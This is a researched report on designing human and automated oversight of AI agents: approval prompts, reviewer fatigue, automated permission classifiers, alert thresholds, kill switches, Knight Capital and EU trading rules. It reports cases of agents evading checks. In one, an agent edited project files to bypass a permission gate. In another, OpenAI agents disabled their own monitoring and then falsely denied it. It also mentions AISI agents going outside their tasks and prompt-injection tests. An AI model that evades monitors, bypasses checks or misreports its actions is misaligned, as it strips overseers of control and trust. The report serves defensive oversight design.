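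Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks with harmful code hidden inside a tool the user asked the agent to run. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. In 102 matching tasks where the tool was harmless, Caper wrongly blocked only 1%. Approvers that relied on text tended to block the dangerous and harmless versions alike. Giving a model predicted effects reduced harm but not false blocking, while giving it observed effects reduced both.

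Caper's approver is a model, so the test doesn't show how much the same report would help a person. The method also works only inside the closed environment. Caper switches the network off because payments and emails can't be tried out and then rolled back. For those actions, the reviewer needs an exact preview showing an email's full message, attachments and real addresses, or a payment's amount and the name of the account holder.

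More information doesn't help reviewers much if they look for the wrong thing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who oversaw AI agents. The participants tested and inspected the agents' work but left out the one check that would have revealed a hidden fault. Their confidence hardly varied between tasks, although their success in finding defects varied a lot. A good prompt therefore shows the decisive fact so that the reviewer doesn't have to look it up. For a late-delivery refund, it would show the promised date beside the actual one.

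An agent's explanation can persuade a reviewer to make a bad decision, so Anthropic removes it from what its automated reviewer sees. When Anthropic put the agent's messages and tool results back in, the reviewer did worse on a test of real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. A person probably needs some explanation to understand a request, but the prompt can show the order first and the agent's reason below it.

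### Letting unrelated work continue

An agent can keep working while one of its actions is held for review. Nannini and colleagues propose pausing only the steps that depend on the held action, so the agent can answer the next customer while a €300 refund is pending. They worry that a bottleneck would otherwise tempt organisations to reduce the scope of oversight.

The software would find dependent steps by tracing which data they use, but this will miss some connections. Suppose the agent also plans to send the customer a replacement table. The shipping order uses no data from the refund, so the software would let it proceed, even though the shop meant the customer to have either a refund or a new table, not both. The shop has to add such rules to the software. When the software can't determine whether two steps are connected, it can hold both if a delay would do little harm.

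### Approving a plan, approving an action or interrupting the work

A person who approves a plan makes one decision about the whole task, before the agent has done anything. This is a good time to catch a wrong goal, such as a plan to refund every customer affected by a delay when the shop owes money only to some, but a poor time to catch a wrong account number, which may not appear until the agent reaches that step. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A safer arrangement limits approval to the steps listed in the plan and requires a new approval prompt when the agent departs from them.

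Approving each action is more exact than approving a plan, but it requires many more decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of individual permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. Anthropic suggests that many users click through prompts reflexively. The approval rate can't prove this, because most prompts concern harmless commands that users ought to approve. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they spotted a danger. Still, the difference is a reason to put important choices into the plan, where people seem more willing to object.

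Interrupting work in progress lets the agent work without waiting, but some of the work is already done when the person steps in. Suppose the shop's agent sends an email every two seconds and an employee needs 90 seconds to notice a mistake and press stop. By then, 45 customers have received the wrong message. If the agent sent one email a minute, only one or two would have. Interruption therefore suits long jobs made of small steps but is useless for a single large payment.

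Real-time oversight also requires somebody to keep watching. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, cites the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver was watching a television show on her phone, and investigators also faulted Uber's system for doing too little to detect such distraction.

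The shop can combine all three. The employee approves the plan for a mass mailing, approves the final text and recipient list as one action, and then watches the first few messages go out slowly.

### How often people stop a dangerous command

Before making auto mode, its automated reviewer, the default in Claude Code, Anthropic compared it with people. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

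People blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people blocked only six that auto mode allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

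Requiring approval from both a person and auto mode would have reduced missed commands only slightly, from 116 (11.0%) to 110 (10.4%).

That is less than you would expect from the two separate catch rates. If people had noticed the commands that auto mode missed as often as they noticed others, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. They caught six, so these commands were probably harder for people to catch too. The earlier calculation for the recruitment company, in which a second reviewer caught 60% of what the first had missed, assumed that the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated. A company should measure how often two checks miss the same things before relying on them.

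People also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The obvious explanation is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, but testers who received that many prompts may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Shorter sessions would solve only a small part of the problem, because people missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

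The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have taken less care than an owner would. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas real mistakes often look reasonable. Anthropic was also testing its own product and doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands.

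The result shows how far a frequent, routine prompt can fall short, though it doesn't give a catch rate for an accountant who approves five unusual payments a day. Even if developers working on their own projects were five times as good as the testers, they would catch only 68%, well below the 90% that the recruitment company needed.

### What happens in ordinary use

Many users avoid permission prompts when they can. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A company that wants approval for every action therefore has to compare auto mode with what its staff will actually do, and they may switch the prompts off.

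Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

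This comparison uses real work, which the experiment couldn't, but it is weaker evidence about cause because users chose their own mode, and those who approved commands by hand may have worked on riskier systems. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, perhaps because those sessions run longer, the percentage for auto mode falls even if the amount of harm stays the same.

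Automated review has since become the usual arrangement. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### What automated reviewers miss

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without further checks, since the user can usually reverse such edits. Most other actions go to a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked. The classifier's fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders those actions. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, compared with 8.5% for the first stage alone.

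Reducing false alarms also increased misses. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the full system missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

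Anthropic collected those 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. Some of the employees had clearly noticed a problem in their own work, a group missing from the paid experiment, and a few may have caught actions the classifier would have let through. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In August, after the much better results against paid testers, it still recommended that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

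*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test of Claude Code's auto mode, found a much larger gap. The test used requests with a clear purpose but an unclear scope, such as cancelling "stale" jobs when similar jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode let through about four in five of the unsafe actions. Many never reached the classifier because, when the expected tool was missing, the agent edited a project file to get the same result, and auto mode doesn't check such edits. It also allowed most of the unsafe actions it did check.

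Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their result directly with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also published in April, before Anthropic described several improvements. But any company can learn from the gap in coverage. If the shop's agent can change a refund by editing a spreadsheet that the payment service reads every night, checking only the payment tool won't stop it.

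Instructions planted in the text an agent reads can also hijack it. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attempts succeeded in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the models themselves provided most of the protection.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, accepts that constantly asking people for confirmation doesn't make them behave safely. But he points to the 11% of dangerous commands that auto mode missed, and wants more independent confirmation of the results on hijacking. He asks how auto mode could stop an agent from installing an apparently useful package that secretly sends data out. Running the package first in a closed environment, as Caper does, could reveal this if the package tries to send data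 during the trial.

### Does an automated reviewer count as human oversight?

A model that blocks 89% of dangerous commands may be an excellent safeguard, but it doesn't count as human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act. The European Commission's text requires that "natural persons" be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, including by overriding and stopping it. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues likewise define oversight as a human activity that typically takes place while the system runs.

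People write the model's rules, but someone who wrote a rule in June isn't judging a payment in September. People also receive the cases the model can't settle, but they oversee only those cases. They never see the harmful actions that the model wrongly allowed.

The automated reviewer is best treated as part of the system's design, because it reduces the share of harmful actions before a person gets involved and so lowers the catch rate that the person needs. If 20 of the shop's refunds were wrong each month and an automated reviewer stopped 89% of them, 2.2 would remain. People would need to catch about 9% of those to get below a limit of two. The 89% rate was measured on coding commands, so the shop would have to measure its own.

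For actions that could do severe and irreversible harm, the shop should send the request to a person even when the automated reviewer approves it. It should also have people check a random sample of the other approvals, because otherwise nobody will learn which kinds of mistakes the reviewer allows.

### Loss of skill and attention

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" by damaging the abilities it requires. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation". As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice, yet must still step in when something unusual happens. An employee who has approved refunds for two years without handling a complaint may no longer recognise an unreasonable one.

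Real-time approval could also make agents worse. Developers may use approvals as evidence that an agent did well and train it accordingly. If tired people approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training can reward the agent for producing more of them. This can happen without the developer intending it, because careful and careless approvals look the same in the data.

The evidence that overseers lose attention within a session is stronger than the evidence that they lose skills over time. Anthropic's experiment supports the first claim but did not examine skills over months or years. For long-term effects, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other kinds of automation, early studies of AI users and developers' own accounts. These sources make it plausible that people who oversee agents lose their skill, but they don't show how quickly.

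Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a user to judge, whereas an agent asks its user to authorise actions while a longer plan is already under way. They partly accept the argument that better tools will solve the problem, but point out that no interface can fix a shift that is too long or a reviewer who doesn't know the work.

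Their remedies include changes to the prompt, the working day and the job:

- The reviewer records her own decision before she sees the agent's recommendation.
- The agent groups related actions so that she can judge them together.
- Software checks anything that doesn't need human judgement.
- The organisation enforces breaks, rotates reviewers and has them regularly do the underlying work without AI.
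- The reviewer doesn't personally benefit from approving the action, and no target rewards her for speed.

Some of these take little time at low volume. If the shop's reviewer spends 30 seconds writing down the refund she would give, ten refunds a day take five extra minutes. At 100 a day, they take 50 minutes, and she will be tempted to write whatever the agent usually proposes. The shop should start with breaks, rotation, separated roles and planted errors because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, these work even when a reviewer's judgement has already declined.

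### Responsibility without control

A person can also be present mainly to take the blame. Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, warns that civil servants may be formally accountable for decisions made with AI while lacking the time or understanding to influence them. In Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), she describes this as setting the human up for failure. Nannini and colleagues summarise her legal analysis with the phrase "liability sponge", meaning that the overseer absorbs responsibility for failures they can't realistically prevent. The organisation may then weaken its other safeguards because it believes the person will catch everything.

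For the furniture shop, this would mean raising the agent's refund cap from €100 to €5,000 because an employee now approves each payment. If she catches only some of the wrong refunds, the shop is worse protected than before and can blame her for the ones she misses.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says real-time oversight can be the most consequential kind because people can still intervene before an output takes effect, but it is cautious about how often they can use that opportunity. It sets four conditions for effective oversight: the reviewer has a way to intervene, the information to judge the decision, the authority to override it, and intentions that fit the role.

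Public authorities have failed to meet these conditions even when people formally made the decision. In Poland, employment advisers could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. A better approval screen would not have solved either problem.

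In a talk summarised in Langer and colleagues' report, Langer and Sterz argue that overseers are effective only if they are morally responsible, which depends on their having enough control and knowledge. By that standard, an employer is wrong to blame a reviewer for a decision she couldn't understand or stop. One way to prevent this is to store what each prompt displayed, when it appeared and how many others the reviewer had answered that day. An investigator can then judge whether she had a fair chance to understand the decision and stop it.

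Fink's remedy is to define the purpose of oversight in advance and give people tasks they do well. She considers people poor at double-checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs but well suited to hearing from those affected. The shop's employee might miss a wrong amount among 50 prompts and still be very good at resolving a customer's complaint about it. Resolving complaints is valuable, but it happens after the payment, so it can't replace a check on an action that nobody can undo.

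### How much credit to give a human response

Engineers at chemical plants and refineries have had to quantify human reliability for decades. To calculate how much a set of safeguards reduces the risk of an accident, they give each one "credit", usually expressed as the factor by which it reduces the risk. A safeguard that fails one time in ten reduces the risk tenfold.

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. It allows for one in 100 at best, with exceptional care in alarms, instructions and training. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* credits a basic safety alarm and the operator's response to it with reducing risk by a factor of up to ten. Slides from HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) report that IEC 61511, an international standard for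 safety systems in the process industries, allows a risk reduction factor of less than ten for a plant's basic control system, including its operators' actions.

Practitioners commonly credit an operator's response to an alarm with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* reports that some give it no credit, while others allow more than a factor of ten.

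The same calculation can be applied to Anthropic's experiment by dividing one by the share of dangerous actions missed:

| Check | Share missed | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | 86.4% | 1.2 times |
| Paid testers after 50 or more prompts | About 95% | 1.05 times |
| Auto mode | 11.0% | 9 times |
| Auto mode and a tester | 10.4% | 9.6 times |
| Typical industrial assumption for an operator | 10% | 10 times |

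An industrial operator has an easier task in one respect, because a sensor has already detected a problem and the alarm calls for a particular response. Most approval prompts appear when nothing is wrong, and the reviewer has to find any problem herself. The shop can make its prompts more like alarms by showing them rarely and stating a specific concern, such as that a refund would go to an account the customer has never used.

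The earlier recruitment example assumed that a reviewer would recognise 95% of wrongful rejections. That would reduce missed wrongful rejections 20-fold, twice the reduction typically credited in industry, so a company shouldn't assume it without testing. A cautious plan would start at 90% only if reviewers are trained and have enough time and specific information. It would start much lower for people who answer routine prompts all day.

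### Testing reviewers with planted cases

The shop can use invented refunds to test its approval prompts, just as it can to test later review. When testing the prompts, the software must also block payment if the reviewer approves an invented refund. Staff should know that the shop runs these tests, but not when.

The number of planted cases the shop needs depends on the catch rate it wants to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that a reviewer catches at least 90% of them, the shop needs 29 cases with no misses, because someone who catches exactly 90% would get 29 right in a row less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). If the reviewer misses one, the shop needs 46 cases, and if they miss two, it needs 61. At one a day, 29 cases take almost six working weeks. Pooling several reviewers' results is faster, but a good average can hide one person who misses half.

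The planted cases should resemble real mistakes in difficulty and frequency. If one in 100 real requests is wrong but one in five test requests is, the reviewer will probably look harder during the test than usual. Some cases should come late in a long shift, and some should look plausible until she checks the order. The shop should also record how often she refuses valid refunds, since a reviewer who refuses everything would get a perfect score on the planted cases.

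A test can compare prompt designs as well as reviewers. The shop could show the agent's reason first in half the prompts and the order details first in the other half, then see which version leads to more correct refusals. If several reviewers miss the same planted case, the cause is more likely to be the prompt than inattention.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest using a missed case to trigger a break, rotation or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start aiming for a good score. The shop should keep the results out of pay decisions, because a reviewer who fears a bad score may refuse every unusual refund.

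### When no person can react in time

A reviewer can miss a deadline even when she works quickly. Suppose five prompts arrive together, each takes three minutes to review, and all five actions must happen within ten minutes. She finishes three reviews in nine minutes, but the last two are too late. A second reviewer would solve this, but wouldn't help if the deadline were two seconds, because a single review takes longer than that.

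The company should then look for a way to delay the action. An agent that books travel can reserve a room with free cancellation and ask for approval before the cancellation period ends. An agent that sends messages can send them more slowly. If the action can't be delayed, people can approve a narrow rule in advance, such as a maximum price and a list of permitted sellers, and software can block everything outside it. Each purchase within the rule then goes ahead without human approval, so the company must be able to bear the harm of any mistake the rule allows.

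Real-time oversight also shouldn't rely on the agent to recognise when it needs help. The EDPS warns that automated systems often can't judge their own limits, and recommends safeguards that halt or change their actions in conditions they can't handle. For the travel agent, a safeguard could automatically stop any purchase priced far outside the usual range, whether or not the agent flags it.

If the remaining risk is too high, the company has to prevent the AI system from taking the action. Assigning an employee to approve something that will happen before she can read it adds no protection and makes her accountable for the result.

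## Continuous monitoring

Approval prompts and next-day log entries each show a reviewer a single action. The reviewer can't see some faults this way, because each action looks reasonable and only the combined effect is wrong.

### What single actions don't reveal

Drift is a gradual change in what a system does or how well it does it. An AI agent can drift without anyone editing it because it may accumulate memory and adjust to feedback, as Nannini and colleagues explain. Suppose the furniture shop's agent saves a note that a full refund calmed an angry customer, and then offers full refunds a little more readily each week. A reviewer who compares Friday's refunds with Thursday's will see nothing odd, and would have to compare them with refunds from last March to notice the change.

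Error rates can also rise because the work has changed. If the shop starts selling garden furniture and the agent misreads the terms for it, the share of wrong refunds might go from 1% to 3%. A reviewer who reads five random refunds a day is unlikely to notice, because she would find no mistake on 95% of days before the change and on 86% of days after it. Gaube and colleagues give fairness between groups as another example of something people have to monitor across many decisions.

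Small actions can add up to a large loss. A €5 voucher for an unhappy customer is easy to defend, but an agent that gives out 200 of them a day costs the shop €1,000 a day.

Agents can also interact badly. Suppose one agent cancels orders with incomplete addresses, and another reinstates orders that were cancelled without a customer's request. Both follow their instructions, so the same order is repeatedly cancelled and reinstated, and the customer gets two emails each time. The fault is obvious only on a chart of actions per order.

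### From baseline to safe state

Monitoring starts with a baseline, a record of how the system behaves when it is working acceptably. The shop should check a few weeks of refunds thoroughly before using them as a baseline, since otherwise it may record a fault as normal. It also needs a separate baseline for each unusual period, such as the weeks of returns after Christmas.

The baseline should stay fixed until a person decides to change it. If the shop compares each month with the previous one and sets an alert for a 20% rise, an error rate that grows by 10% a month will never trigger the alert, although the rate more than triples in a year.

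The signals are the figures the shop compares with the baseline. Useful ones include refunds per 100 complaints, actions the permission system refused, decisions staff reversed, and emails to addresses the agent has never used before. Customers' complaints reflect harm more directly but arrive days later. The shop should take the figures from the payment service and the email provider where it can, for the same reason that it checks the agent's log against their records.

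A threshold determines when a signal becomes an alert, and the alert has to go to a named person. If it goes to a channel that 40 people read, each may assume somebody else is dealing with it. The shop should also name a deputy and set a deadline for responding. For example, if nobody responds within ten minutes, the software could pause the agent.

The person who gets the alert needs to be able to suspend the agent, as a reviewer can, and should also be able to slow it. Slowing it is useful when she isn't sure there is a fault. If she limits the agent to five refunds an hour while she investigates, customers still get answers and any loss grows slowly.

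Finally, the agent needs a safe state to stop in. Cutting it off halfway through a refund could leave the money paid but the order still marked as unpaid, and the next employee to open the case might pay again. A safe stop for this agent would mean that it:

- accepts no new complaints
- finishes or cancels any refund already under way
- leaves held payments on hold
- gives staff a list of open cases

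The stop must also halt work that the agent has already handed off. If the agent has scheduled 500 messages with the email provider, pausing the agent won't stop them. The shop should rehearse a stop and measure how long it takes, because that delay is part of the reaction time.

### Setting an alert threshold

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions each working day and the permission system normally refuses two of them, for instance because a refund exceeds the cap. A refused action does no harm, but more refusals may mean that the agent is attempting things it shouldn't, some of which will get through. A fault raises the refusal rate to six per 1,000.

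The count varies by chance even when nothing has changed. If refusals are independent of one another, the chance of exactly *k* refusals in a period that averages *m* is approximately:

**mᵏ × e⁻ᵐ / k!**

This is the Poisson distribution. Over one day, *m* is 2 normally and 6 after the fault. Over five days, it is 10 normally and 30 after the fault. Adding up the chances at or above each threshold gives the figures below, which assume 250 working days a year and a fault that begins at the start of a period:

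| Period counted | Alert at | False alarms a year | Chance of an alert in the first period after the fault | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 5 refusals | 13 | 71% | 1.4 days |
| One day | 6 refusals | 4 | 55% | 1.8 days |
| One day | 8 refusals | 0.3 | 26% | 3.9 days |
| Five days | 20 refusals | 0.2 | 98% | 5.1 days |

Counting refusals over five days separates the two rates much better than counting them daily. A daily alert at eight refusals produces almost as few false alarms as the five-day count, but it has only a 77% chance of going off within the first five days of the fault, compared with 98% for the five-day count. However, the five-day count can't give a warning before the fifth day.

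An alert at six refusals a day also has a 98% chance of going off within five days, and usually does so much sooner. But it raises four false alarms a year instead of one in about six years. If the fault also lets through ten wrong €40 refunds a day, the average loss before an alert is about €720 with the daily count and €2,040 with the five-day count. The smaller loss easily justifies spending half an hour on each of the four false alarms, so the shop should count daily.

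The answer changes if the shop watches 30 signals this way. If they vary independently, at least one will give a false alarm on about 39% of working days, and staff may start dismissing alerts just as they dismiss routine approval prompts. With five-day counts, the same 30 signals would produce about five false alarms a year. A sensible compromise is to count daily for the few signals closest to serious harm and weekly for the rest.

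The shop can also total the counts from the last five days every evening instead of waiting for the week to end. With the threshold still at 20, this has at least a 69% chance of giving an alert by the third day of the fault. The total would reach 20 by chance on about one day a year.

Real refusals are rarely independent. A refused agent may retry several times within a minute, so one awkward complaint could produce six refusals and a false alarm. The shop should therefore count affected cases instead of attempts, and test the threshold on its own past data before relying on the formula.

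### When a stop comes soon enough

No alert threshold can prevent a single irreversible action, because the alert comes after the action. If the agent emails a medical file to the wrong address, there may be no alert at all, since it is one email among hundreds. Monitoring sometimes gives a warning beforehand, for example when the agent is blocked several times from attaching confidential files, but the first attempt may succeed.

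Monitoring can be enough by itself when each action does little harm, the harm builds up slowly and a stop takes effect in time. The company can check this with a simple product:

**harm before the stop = harmful actions per hour × harm of each × hours to notice, decide and stop**

Wrong refunds cost the shop €400 a day and an alert almost always comes within five days, so the shop loses about €2,000 in a bad case, plus whatever the agent pays out after the alert before somebody stops it. If the shop can bear a €3,000 loss, it doesn't need a person to check each refund. But if the same fault produced 1,000 wrong refunds an hour, the shop would lose €40,000 in the first hour, and even a prompt response to the daily count would come much too late.

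### Knight Capital

Financial firms were dealing with this problem before anyone used AI agents. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost over $460 million in 2012 because of a software fault that lasted about 45 minutes. The software followed fixed rules and was not an AI agent, but it acted without approval and much faster than people could follow. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

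Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. On 1 August, one of its eight servers was still running old code, which kept sending these smaller orders after the customers' orders had been filled. Knight made four million trades from 212 customer orders. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed $3.15 billion of shares it had sold.

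Starting at 8:01 that morning, before any of those trades, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that identified the router and an error in it. The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to find the fault. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read such messages when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

Senior staff noticed large positions building up when the market opened. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collecting the trades had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to the router. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

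Knight had no procedure for such an incident either. While the router was still trading, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run the old code too. A tested way to disconnect the router would have helped far more than a quick diagnosis, because the firm was losing an average of about $10 million a minute.

Even with a perfect alert, a person who took one minute to react would have let through about 89,000 trades at the average rate. At that speed, the first response has to be automatic. The SEC criticised Knight for not comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it. Such a check could have stopped the router automatically, and Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

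### How EU trading rules combine the modes

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to use several controls at once:

| Control | What the firm must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | Block orders outside set limits on price, value or volume, and cap the number of messages | Before the order reaches the market |
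| Real-time monitoring | Watch for disorderly trading and alert staff | Alerts within five seconds of the event |
| Post-trade checks | Track the firm's exposure and match its logs with outside records | Continuous, with matching in real time where outside records allow |
| Market surveillance | Look for signs of market manipulation | Alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by its end if the process is partly manual |
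| Kill function | Cancel any or all orders that have not yet been executed | Immediately |

The limits come first because a firm can make thousands of trades in five seconds. Knight averaged about 7,400 in that time. The Regulation also requires software that disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions and keeps it disabled until a designated employee turns it back on. A shop could copy this by pausing its agent after, say, 30 refunds in an hour.

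The kill function cancels only orders that are still waiting. Completed trades stand, and the firm has to make offsetting trades to close the resulting positions. Firms must therefore plan how to manage these positions, and they must be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorder in the market. To cancel the right orders, they also need to know which algorithm, trader or client sent each one. For the same reason, a company with several AI agents should give each its own login.

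Other provisions deal with weaknesses like those at Knight. Every year, firms must test their systems and controls with twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months, which should reveal a monitoring screen that falls behind. They must periodically test whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours. The trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor it, and so must a risk control function that does not report to that trader.

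These rules still apply. In February 2026, the EU's financial markets regulator issued a non-binding briefing to complement them, partly because national authorities had supervised pre-trade controls and testing differently (ESMA, 2026). The law firm Macfarlanes notes that the Regulation doesn't explicitly mention AI, but that supervisors expect firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in their annual self-assessments.

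The rules haven't prevented every accident. Nordic markets had a flash crash, a very sudden fall in prices, in 2022, four years after the rules took effect. According to the consultancy Deloitte, ESMA and national authorities followed up in 2024 by reviewing firms' pre-trade controls. Trading is also an easier case than most work by AI agents. Orders have a standard format, a firm can express its exposure in money, and it can usually close an unwanted position at some price. A company can limit its agent's payments in much the same way, but it can't set a maximum value for the harm an email could cause.

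### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's control

AI agents are harder to monitor than Knight's router because they can change the systems around them and may behave in ways that are hard to follow. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a December report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many of the properties that make advanced AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

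The agent must therefore not control the monitor. Its login should not let it change thresholds, silence alerts or edit the monitoring software. The stop function should withdraw the agent's access, so that stopping it doesn't depend on its cooperation. Similarly, under EU trading rules, when clients trade through another firm's connection to the market, their orders must pass through that firm's controls, and only the firm may change the limits.

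This separation is hardest to keep with coding agents, which may come across monitoring code during ordinary work. A company can store that code where the agent can't write, or require a person's approval for any change to it. It also has to notice when the monitor stops working, since a disabled monitor and a well-behaved agent both produce no alerts. One simple check is to send a harmless test event through the system every hour and alert somebody outside the agent's team if it doesn't arrive.

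### When the results call for a different mode

An alert calls for an immediate response, such as pausing the agent. Changing the mode of oversight is a slower decision, and the company should make it when monitoring contradicts the figures it used to make its original choice.

Suppose the shop issues 3,000 refunds a month and can accept five mistakes. It expects 0.1% of refunds to be wrong, or three a month, so it relies on monitoring alone. If the error rate settles at 0.3%, it can expect nine mistakes, and somebody has to catch at least 44% of them (1 − 5/9). The shop then needs to review refunds before paying them or require approval for the riskiest ones. It can also exceed its limit without the agent getting worse. If it grows to 6,000 refunds a month at the original error rate, it can expect six mistakes.

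Some findings should prompt a new assessment without any calculation of averages:

- The agent has taken an action that isn't in the inventory.
- A mistake did more harm than the assessment allowed for, or avoided doing so only by luck.
- A rehearsal or a real stop took longer than planned.
- Staff regularly dismiss alerts without looking into them.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after agents went outside their task and acted against real people. Before resuming, it tightened control of internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests.

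For high-risk systems, drift can also have legal consequences. Under the AI Act, a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment may count as a "substantial modification" if it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues note that expected adaptation is particularly hard to distinguish from substantial modification in agents. A provider that kept its original baseline can at least show how much the agent's behaviour has changed since the first assessment.

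The company should require less evidence to tighten oversight than to relax it. If it requires approval for a month because of a chance rise in errors, it wastes some of its reviewers' time. If it drops approval after one quiet month, it may not have seen enough refunds to know whether the fault has gone.

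## Email and payments

"Can use email" is too vague an entry in an inventory of what an agent can do, because it covers at least five actions that need different oversight. "Can make payments" is also too vague, because a company may have two months to reverse one payment and ten seconds to stop another.

### Five things an agent can do with email

Reading a message changes nothing by itself, but it gives the agent information that it may later send to somebody. Drafting is nearly as safe, because a draft stays in the account until somebody sends it. A company that lets its agent draft but not send in effect requires human approval for every message, although the person who presses "send" may not read the draft first.

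When an agent emails a colleague, the company controls both mailboxes, but an email to a customer leaves a copy on a system the company doesn't control. Nannini and colleagues add that the recipient may not know an AI system is involved, and so would have less reason to question an odd message.

Gmail keeps a deleted message in its bin for 30 days, and anyone with access to the account can restore it during that time. Permanent deletion skips the bin, so the company can recover the message only if it has another copy.

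### Why "undo send" and recall have limits

Gmail's "undo send" works by delaying delivery. Google (2009) introduced the feature with a five-second hold and warned that it "can't pull back an email that's already gone". Five seconds is still the default, but users can extend the hold to 30 (Levine, 2023, *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*).

Gmail's thirty-second hold is long enough for someone who notices a missing attachment just after clicking send, but not for a reviewer who reads an agent's log the next morning. According to the original announcement, Gmail would still send the message if the browser crashed during the hold. That suits a person who meant to send it but gives an absent reviewer no protection.

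A company can route the agent's messages through an outbox that holds them for four working hours. If a reviewer opens the outbox every two hours and needs half an hour to read the messages and cancel mistakes, she has time to stop any message she recognises as wrong. Customers then wait half a day for a reply, so the company will want to hold only the messages that justify the delay.

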